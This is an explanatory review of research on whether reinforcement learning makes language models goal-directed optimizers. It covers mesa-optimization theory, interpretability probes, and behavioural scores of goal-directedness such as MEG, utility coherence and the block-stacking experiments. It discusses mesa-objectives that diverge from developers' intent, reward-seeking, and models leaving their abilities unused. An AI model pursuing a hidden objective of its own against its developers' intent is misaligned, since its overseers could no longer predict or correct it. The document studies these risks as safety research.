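# Measuring goal-directedness and internal search in language models before and after reinforcement learning

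## What would it mean for a language model to become an optimizer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict existing text. They then train it further, often with reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that score the network's outputs and make high-scoring outputs more likely. AI safety researchers ask whether this further training could turn a text predictor into an optimizer, meaning a system that searches for ways to reach an objective it represents internally. This matters for safety because an optimizer may reach its objective by means that nobody foresaw, and because that objective may differ from the one its developers intended.

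### From predicting text to earning reward

A number puzzle can serve as an example for all the stages. The goal is to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each number once. One solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.

Next-token pretraining comes first. The network processes enormous quantities of text, and after each stretch the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it computes, to give more probability to the token that came next. If the puzzle appears on a web page above its solution, the adjustment makes that solution more likely, but it does the same for a wrong answer in a forum thread. The resulting network, called a base model, may respond to the puzzle by solving it or by adding four more puzzles, as if the text were a worksheet.

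In supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect the kind of response they want, such as a clear worked solution, and continue training the network to predict those responses. This changes the training text but keeps prediction as the objective.

In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. RL then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model. People may prefer a tidy, confident solution even if its arithmetic is wrong. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.

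RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run, such as whether an expression equals 24 and uses each number once. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RL as the dominant recipe. It links verifiable rewards to longer written reasoning (the text a model produces before its answer) and to passages in which the model checks its own work. A tuned model is a base model that has gone through any of these later stages.

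### Goal-like behaviour and internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. A network that met this definition while solving the puzzle would generate candidate expressions somewhere in its layers, work out what each one equals, compare the results with 24 and pass on one that fits. A network that had learned only that 24 is often 6 × 4 and that 8 ÷ 8 is a handy way to get 1 could print the same answer.

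Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so its inputs and outputs alone do not settle the question. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search itself, since its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is also a search, over possible weights, but the network it finds need not run a search of its own. If that network is an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. They contrast the mesa-objective with the behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from watching the system act. Anything, even a brick, has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense that it perfectly achieves the aim of doing whatever it does.

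We therefore need to distinguish behaving as if pursuing a goal from searching internally. A conventional chess engine does both, while a bottle cap does no search and has a goal only in a trivial sense. Systems with only one of these properties are more instructive.

A chess player could beat nearly everyone by following a table that listed a strong move for every position. The player would seem to set traps and parry threats, and would adjust to whatever the opponent tried, but each move would take only a single lookup. The table doesn't generate or compare alternatives, and any search happened earlier, when somebody filled it in. Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, but endgame tablebases do store solved results for positions with up to seven pieces. A program that uses one looks up the result of each legal move and picks the best, which is a search one move deep. The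 difference between retrieval and search is therefore partly one of degree, and the 2019 definition doesn't set a minimum amount of search.

Suppose a network receives chess positions and has to estimate how many seconds a human player will think before moving. It might do this well by examining candidate moves, scoring what follows from each, finding the best one and registering how hard it was to find. It then outputs a number of seconds and discards the move. Because the network contains a search and a representation of good chess, it is an optimizer under a literal reading of the definition. But the danger Hubinger and colleagues describe involves a system that uses its objective to choose among its own outputs, and this network doesn't choose its time estimate that way. Evidence that RL had produced an optimizer of the worrying sort would have to show both that the network searches and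 that the result of the search determines what it does.

It is also uncertain whether the two properties occur together in practice. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to produce coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. As an example of a network that can run a search, they cite TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built in a tree search. They suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar algorithm on its own.

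### What RL might produce

Even before RL, a base model can write goal-directed text without having the goals that the text expresses. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compares a base model to a law of physics, which applies equally to a scheming person and a rock. A base model can write a smuggler who plans routes and bribes as easily as it can write the inspector who catches him. janus expected this because of how base models are trained. Human text records people with incompatible goals who pursue them imperfectly, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not anybody's attempt to achieve anything. The network also never generates text during pretraining whose consequences anyone evaluates, so pretraining does not push it to prefer some consequences to others.

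RL removes that last condition. The model writes whole responses, a grader scores them, and the update favours whatever led to high scores. Some researchers expect this to produce optimizers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, recalled the odds he gave at the start of 2024. He put a 20 to 25% chance on catastrophic problems arising because enough outcome-based RL, on tasks that involve influencing the world over long horizons, selects for misaligned agents. He gave 5 to 10% for such problems arising from larger pretrained models alone. These are odds of harm, so they understate how likely he thought some shift toward agency was.

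In a related argument, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A model that aims for a high score can apply one rule to every training task, while a model with a different goal has to work out each time that scoring well will serve it. But simplicity is a weak guide when training starts from a network that has already learned other mechanisms. One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* agreed that selecting for goal-directed agents over long contexts makes models more like optimizers, but thought the effect was too weak to overcome the well-behaved characters that pretraining supplies and the monitoring that developers add.

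Others expect the model to remain a predictor after RL, with its probabilities redistributed. Hubinger himself examined this possibility with other coauthors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which calls it the RLHF conditioning hypothesis (RLHF is RL from human feedback) and rates it plausible but uncertain. Given the puzzle, a base model spreads its probability over careful solvers, careless ones and people making jokes. On this hypothesis, RL shifts probability to the careful solvers, and the network still predicts what such a person would write. Korbak and colleagues support this view with a mathematical result showing that RL with a penalty on distance from the base model amounts, in the limit, to a Bayesian update of that model. Actual tuned models depart from this limit in at least one respect, because they often settle on one kind of successful response and stop producing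 others that are just as good. An exact update would not cause this.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a more recent version, in which a base model learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their case is that a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can easily adapt that ability to fit the new training, so it doesn't need to develop a second source of agency. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they describe a range of alternatives, from a network that has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant to one that is a neutral simulation engine.

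Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility that is hard to classify. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it acquires a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system pursues engagement even if none of the characters does. It is an optimizer under the 2019 definition if the mechanism compares characters against an internal measure of engagement, but it is closer to the chess table if the mechanism responds to a few fixed cues. An observer can't tell which is the case from outside the system.

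In one experiment, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. They then had the model continue the user's message, so that it was predicting the result of the flip rather than speaking as the Assistant. In one case, with the preferred task on heads, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The bias toward the preferred task held across 50 variants, whereas the base model usually stayed near even odds. Later training had therefore changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's own lines, which is hard to reconcile with a strictly neutral engine. But the comparison does not separate the effect of RL from that of other training stages, and the biased predictions are evidence of a preference, not of internal search.

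A third expectation is that RL builds up a collection of habits that worked. In the common RL algorithms for language models, reward is a number that sets the direction and size of a weight update. If a model happens to try the factors of 24 and solves the puzzle, the update makes it more likely to try factors next time. Nothing in this step requires the model to represent or want reward. Selecting for one trait also often produces a different one. Hubinger and colleagues observe that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet people place little explicit value on spreading their genes. They also imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, and that could as easily learn to seek red objects.

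Language models pose a particular difficulty for the habits view because their pretraining text discusses rewards and graders. Before RL begins, they may already contain computations about reward that an update could strengthen. The view is also narrower than it first appears, because it only rules out reward itself becoming the goal, and a habit can include a search. A model that learned to search through expressions for one equal to 24 would be an optimizer whose objective was solving the puzzle, even if getting a high score was not part of that objective.

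### How far apart predictors and optimizers are

The change from a predictor to an optimizer may be small. *Conditioning Predictive Models* states this idea most clearly. To predict humans, who pursue long-term goals, a base model needs machinery capable of long-term optimization, even if it uses that machinery only for prediction. Training might then repurpose the machinery relatively easily. The paper sketches how this could happen. RL for helpfulness would first lead the model to predict a very helpful agent. Training would then remove everything except that agent's core optimization process, which would now compute the model's actions directly.

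The same work breaks each kind of system into three parts: a model of the world, a "camera" that tracks some quantity in that world, and a rule for turning what the camera will show into output. A predictor's camera might track the text that appears on certain websites, and its rule is to output the likeliest continuation. An agent's camera might count paperclips, and its rule is to output whatever makes the count highest. Hubinger and his coauthors think the rules probably differ little in how much information it takes to specify them. By that measure, changing a predictor into an agent, or the reverse, is a small step. That does not guarantee that a few training updates would make the change, however, and Hubinger and his coauthors present no experiment to support the argument.

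Some findings fit the idea of repurposing. In the studies that Hu and colleagues survey, base models already contain internal directions associated with backtracking, and RL seems largely to teach a model when to use abilities it already has. The survey also cites work in which models after RL reach solutions absent from the base model, so repurposing may not fully explain the effects of RL. If repurposing is common, a search found in a tuned model could have originated in pretraining. Researchers would need to compare the model before and after RL and test whether the search had gained control of the output.

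### Tools for looking inside a network

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Interpretability researchers analyze these activations to study what networks compute and how.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For the puzzle, they might test whether a probe can recover the intermediate value 6 before the model has written anything. Hu and colleagues describe probes that use activations from particular layers to predict whether a model's answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it.

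To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations during a run and observe the effect on the output. This is called causal intervention. In patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy activations from one run into the same place in the other, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. If activations copied from a puzzle with a different target make the model aim for that target, the patched location carried the target. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, such as the tendency to reconsider an answer. Hu and colleagues report that steering too hard can return a model to its original behaviour.

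Probes and steering often begin with a concept the researcher has in mind, while sparse features offer a way to find concepts without naming them first. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Many of these features represent something recognisable, such as sarcasm or secrecy. Marks and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained on a base model typically still works on the tuned version, so researchers can use it to compare the two. They also warn that representations built from scratch in later training may be harder to interpret than inherited ones. If so, researchers would see mostly the inherited representations and could miss a new optimization process.

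An attribution graph shows how features contribute to a single output. Each node is a feature active on one prompt, and each arrow estimates how much that feature contributed to a later feature or to the final token. Researchers usually compute the arrows on a simplified version of the network, then check the important ones by intervening on the real network. For the puzzle, a graph of learned shortcuts might run from "8 ÷ 8" through "6" to the answer. A graph of internal search would need to show several candidate expressions, some representation of how each compares with 24, and a path through which that comparison determines which expression the model writes.

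## How can goal-directedness be scored from behaviour alone?

An observer who sees only a system's behaviour can test how well a goal predicts that behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to describe a system by its goals when the description helps us predict what it does, whatever goes on inside. Several scores of goal-directedness are calculated from this idea. They differ in which goals are tested and in which alternative explanation the goal is compared with.

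### Predicting choices from a known goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better a noisy maximiser of a utility function predicts a system's choices than uniform guessing does. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and uniform guessing gives every available action the same probability.

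The noisy maximiser takes action a with probability

p(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and Q(a) is the utility to expect after taking a. In a task with several steps, Q(a) allows for noise in the later choices too. The number β sets how reliably the maximiser picks good actions. At β = 0 it guesses uniformly, and at very high β it almost always picks the best action. Of all the ways to reach a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The score is then

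MEG = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)],

where a is now the action the system actually took, n is the number of actions open to it, and the sum runs over its decisions. Because β can take whatever value fits best, a system need not be optimal to score above zero.

If a system picks the better of two options 90% of the time, the best-fitting noisy maximiser does the same, so the system's score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A system that always picks the better option scores ln 2, about 0.69, which is the maximum for two options. A system that chooses at random scores 0. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, just over a quarter of the maximum.

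Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, since half the β then gives the same predictions. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. β can be negative, so a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. The maximum score rises with the number of options and decisions, because a longer task provides more evidence. This makes raw scores from different tasks hard to compare.

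In the two-option example, tuning that raised the probability of the better option from 80% to 90% would nearly double the score, from 0.19 to 0.37. Lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, could have the same effect without training. If a model had a higher MEG after RL than the base model, that would be equally consistent with RL having produced an optimizer or having only redistributed a predictor's probabilities.

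### When the goal is unknown

Researchers often don't know which utility function a system might be maximising, so MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. If the only outcomes are cheese and no cheese, only three functions matter: one that ranks cheese higher, one that ranks it lower and one that ranks the two equally. For richer outcomes, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it together with β until the predictions stop improving. This can stop at a local optimum, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

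They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where a player tries to cross from the top left to the top right without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. With a single goal square, an optimal player scored 37.8 against the known reward and an average of 34.3 when the reward was unknown. If the network can represent the true reward, the second score should be at least as high as the first, so the procedure evidently missed the best fit.

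When the researchers widened the goal to four squares, the known-reward score fell to 18.9, because many more ways of playing did well and success was therefore weaker evidence that the player was aiming for the goal. The unknown-reward score stayed at 35.4. The player always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicted its path better than the real reward did. The goal that best explains a system's behaviour can therefore differ from the goal that shaped it.

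The score also depends on what kind of mistakes a system makes. A player that took one action in ten at random scored 2.4 against the known reward and 26.1 with the reward unknown. A noisy maximiser makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this player was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else, which may explain its low score against the known reward.

MacDermott and colleagues did not test language models, but they warn against scoring a model's goal-directedness toward its own output text. Any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. A language model that always writes its most likely token would therefore get the maximum score on every prompt, both before and after RL. A useful score has to measure goal-directedness toward something the text causes, such as a program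 passing its tests. This outcome can be an immediate one, because a system that can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's events as toward next week's.

### Comparing agents with devices

Uniform guessing is a weak rival, since a system can be highly predictable without pursuing anything. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a stronger one. They call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. Starting from even odds, they apply Bayes' rule:

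P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agents considered, and D is the same average over all the devices.

In their test, a triangle moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent explanation assumes that the triangle is aiming for one of the balloons and errs at some fixed rate. The device explanation assumes that it responds only to the square ahead and its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds overwhelmingly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because no simple rule would have got it there. Neither explanation fitted 100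 random moves well, and the device explanation was slightly favoured, at 92%.

This method rules out some false positives, such as a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall, but it does not detect search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose policy network plays at a high level even without tree search. A description of the network as a device would need a huge list of weights, while the agent description "it wants to win" is short, so the agent description fits better even though the network is entirely reactive. The complete table of chess moves from the previous section would count as an agent for the same reason.

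The result also depends on which devices are on the list. If the list includes every computer program, some devices run an agent inside them, so describing an agent as a device makes the description longer by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative to the observer.

Xu and Rivera (2024) measure goal-directedness without having to list rules and goals. According to Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), their method trains classifiers to predict from a network's activations whether its training objective was sparse or dense. A sparse objective gives feedback only in rare situations, such as on reaching a goal, and a dense one gives it throughout. Xu and Rivera treat sparsity as the mark of goal-directedness. The method is only partly behavioural because it uses activations, and its value depends on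 how closely sparsity tracks goal-directedness. A network can learn a fixed route from a sparse reward or learn to plan from a dense one. RL with verifiable rewards often gives credit only for a finished answer, so such a classifier might detect how a language model was trained without showing whether the training had made it an optimizer.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be read from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only indirect evidence against Xu and Rivera, whose classifiers used activations and distinguished kinds of objective instead of two particular tasks.

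### Consistent preferences

Other researchers check whether a system's choices are consistent, which doesn't require specifying a candidate goal in advance. For example, a system that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea cannot be maximising any fixed utility function over drinks.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The model had to name the outcome it preferred. The researchers put each question in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to every outcome. The fitted probability of preferring x to y is

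P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two means into a probability. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are coherent.

Larger models fitted better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the drinks, whereas random answers would make a quarter cyclic. The preferences also carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, where the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In 20 two-step scenarios, the larger the model, the more closely the value it gave a starting situation matched the value of where that situation would probably lead. That pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making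 a promotion less likely.

These findings show that the models' answers follow a fairly stable ranking, but not that the models act to bring about what they rank highly. A base model that imitated one person with stable preferences would also give consistent answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' rankings become more similar with scale, and suggest that shared pretraining data is the cause. If so, much of the coherence may come from learning to predict that data.

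Their study cannot settle this, because the models they list are all chat or instruction-tuned, with no base models for comparison. They did use supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to answer as a simulated assembly of US citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. This is weak evidence about RL, because the fine-tuning was supervised and the model had already been through post-training. But it shows that training can change a model's stated preferences considerably without making it act on them more often.

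### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look for consistency in a model's mistakes. A model that pursued the wrong goal competently should go wrong in the same way each time. They sample at least 30 responses to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

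Two models can have the same accuracy but different incoherence. Suppose both answer 90% of a set of two-option questions correctly. One gets the same tenth of the questions wrong every time, so its incoherence is 0. The other gets each question wrong one time in ten, so its incoherence is 0.9 if we measure error by squared distance.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questionnaires on safety-related attitudes. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the researchers also split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer half was still substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar.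 Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail at hard tasks, their failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, as toy optimizers that imitate the steps of an algorithm minimizing a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. The networks learned this by predicting an optimizer's recorded steps, so the experiment doesn't show what RL would do.

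The study also does not compare incoherence across training stages. It compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3 only on accuracy. The paper states that language models before RL are not optimizers and must be trained to act as optimizers, but none of its experiments test this premise.

Incoherence is also an uncertain guide to goals. A calculator with a faulty key makes the same mistake every time, yet it has no goal. A model trying to fail a four-option exam might choose at random among the wrong answers. A third of its squared error would then count as variance, even though every answer served its goal.

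### Can behaviour identify a goal?

The oldest objection to all these scores is that any behaviour, even a brick's, trivially fits some goal. MacDermott and colleagues exclude such cases by considering only goals defined over outcomes, not over the system's own actions. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions. Either step removes the trivial goals, but more than one plausible goal can still fit the same behaviour, as with the wide and narrow goals in CliffWorld.

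Two goals that predict a system's choices equally well give the same score, so the score hardly depends on which one we attribute to the system. But the choice of goal matters for predicting what the system will do elsewhere. For example, Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent would score the same for seeking doors as for seeking red objects until it was placed in a maze with a blue door.

Even a well-chosen new maze may not reveal a system's goal if the system misunderstands its surroundings. A mouse that turns left may want what is on the left, or may want something else and wrongly believe it is there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved limits on what an observer can infer about a goal. These limits depend on how far the system's internal model of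 the world differs from the real one, and on how far new situations differ from those observed.

According to earlier work cited by Arghal and colleagues, an experimenter who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, provided the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet those conditions, which is partly why their study of a model navigating a grid also examines the model's activations. Failure at a task is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues (2025) have proposed a score that adjusts for ability.

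Rajcic and Søgaard argue that specifying the goal is already a problem, before any scoring. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the food now or want to claim it for later. MEG scores alone cannot show which level of detail is right. When the utility function is unknown, adding detail to the list of outcomes cannot lower the score, because every utility function over the shorter list is still available. Experiments can narrow the choice, for example by replacing the cheese with another food, but each one tests only the distinctions its designers thought of.

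Some of their other cases are less damaging. They imagine a mouse whose every move ends in the same black hole, so wandering at random is as good as any strategy, and suggest that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on the formal model. But if all moves lead to equal utility, the noisy maximiser assigns every move the same probability, and MEG is zero.

A more practical concern is that people often switch goals partway through a task. Orseau and colleagues therefore let their agent model change goals, with a probability that shrinks as the sequence goes on. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away toward another. The agent model with a fixed goal fit this path worse than the device model did, with a penalty of 92.1 against 64.5 (the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better). Allowing switches cut the agent model's penalty to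 30.3. This method works when switches are rare and the list of goals is short. An agent model that could adopt a new goal at every step would fit almost any path.

A language model's apparent goal may change with every prompt. MacDermott and colleagues suggest including the instruction among the variables that define the goal, so that following different instructions counts as a single pattern. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that when systems respond to each other, each one's best action depends on its guess about the other's reasoning, and the calculations soon become intractable.

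They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They still accept that these scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. Comparing two checkpoints is a relatively suitable setting because the same assumptions can apply to both, but both must also be scored in the same situations. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. If a base model and its tuned version each work through a task in their own way, their scores could differ only because they encountered different situations.

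## Does an agent that falls short lack ability or goal-directedness?

A model that builds a short tower when asked for a tall one may not have tried hard, or it may be unable to tell which blocks are tallest. Scores like MEG do not separate these cases. This is a serious problem when comparing a model before and after RL, because RL usually improves ability. A model that became better at arithmetic would score as more goal-directed on number puzzles even if it tried no harder.

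Researchers disagree about whether ability should count toward goal-directedness. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in the interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's ability to steer the world toward an outcome. They include competence because an agent that cannot carry out a harmful goal poses less danger. In their tests, two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, bargained with a simulated seller and picked profitable business decisions. GPT-4o generally did better, but in the business tasks GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by overspending its budget, while GPT-4o averaged less than one. The results show which model would be the more effective agent, but not whether the weaker one was pursuing profit any less.

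### Correcting for ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove ability from the score. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (achieved return − random return) / (full-use return − random return).

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower, averaged over many attempts. The random return is the return from choosing uniformly at random among the options. The full-use return is what the model would get if it applied all its relevant abilities. The researchers estimate this return by testing those abilities one at a time.

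Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Given how accurately this model can measure blocks, it should reach 18 cm, but it reaches only 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. A perfect builder might reach 19 cm with the same blocks, but the calculation doesn't use that figure, so a model that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has. A model that does worse than chance scores below 0. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

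### The block-stacking experiments

Everitt and colleagues built a text-only world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can reason in writing before each action and then sees the result. In some tasks it has to measure the blocks, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model is told that readings may be noisy and that it can take any number of them. For an 8 cm block, a single reading has a typical error of 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings halves it.

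| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, selecting the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers, despite random disturbances | The three above, plus building a stated arrangement |
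| Combined | Do the same without being given the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the environment replaces one action in five with a random one. It also adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to one reply in five.

The researchers estimate the full-use return by simulation. For Information Gathering, they take a set of blocks from the real runs and add an error to each block's true height. They draw these errors from tests in which the model only had to estimate a height. They then pick the two blocks that look tallest and record the true height of the tower those blocks make. They repeat this 10,000 times to estimate what the model should achieve if it measured as carefully within the larger task as it did in isolation.

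The simulation for Cognitive Effort first draws the number of arrangements the model listed in a separate test, generates that many at random, and adds the model's typical evaluation errors. It then picks the arrangement that looks best and moves some blocks between towers to reproduce the model's typical selection mistakes. For the two tasks that involve building, it also adds the model's construction mistakes.

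The experiments, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers dropped runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Most of these runs came from the smaller models.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they appeared to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task. As intended, the goal-directedness score measured effort separately from success. Claude and Gemini did not solve Plan and Execute perfectly, but they scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built about as well within the full task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly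 in isolation but did no better than the others on Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

The models' clearest weakness was measurement. Every model measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without doing so and built towers that were not the best available.

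However, fewer readings do not always mean less effort toward the goal. To build the tallest tower, a model only has to know which two blocks are tallest, not how tall each one is. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. Everitt and colleagues reply that most models did not choose the best blocks, so taking fewer readings was not justified. Their main score also avoids the problem because it depends on the towers, not the number of readings.

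### What else could explain the gap?

Language models often do worse as a conversation grows longer, which could be mistaken for a lack of effort. To test whether length explained the shortfall, Everitt and colleagues led the three Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation, asking for the height of one block after another before asking for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

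But leading a model through the steps also spares it from deciding what to do next, so part of the gap could come from weak planning. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring before stacking. Even so, in the three tasks that involved dividing blocks into towers, all the models needed a hint before they reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. If RL taught a model to organise its skills better, this score would count the improvement as goal-directedness unless the researchers also tested planning separately.

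The ranking of the models was roughly the same across the four tasks. It mostly held in two further tests, which measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling and how many readings it took when estimating a single height. The Gemini models were exceptions in the first test, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in the second. This is reasonable evidence that the score reflects something stable about each model. But all the tests used the same block world, and several shared subtasks, so an error in measuring one ability could have affected a model's score on more than one task. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

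Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its Information Gathering results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its measured abilities allowed.

All these scores measure pursuit of a goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained the same models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurement. Arike and colleagues found a similar conflict in GPT-4o, which earned poor profits when the most profitable options were illegal or against company values, and they suggest that its harmlessness training may explain this. A low score can therefore mean that a model is pursuing a different goal. If RL gave a model a strong objective of its own, its score for the prompted goal might fall.

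### Knowing what to do and doing it

A more direct way to find unused ability is to check whether a model works out the right action and then fails to take it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model family, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. The model gets 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each with its own unknown average payoff. UCB, a standard algorithm for such problems, adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of buttons it has seldom tried. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB calculation and act on it.

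The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-looking button among those it had already tried. Its written reasoning contained the answer but often did not determine the action. This is good evidence that the model had an ability it didn't use, and it shows why researchers cannot treat written reasoning as a record of how a model chose.

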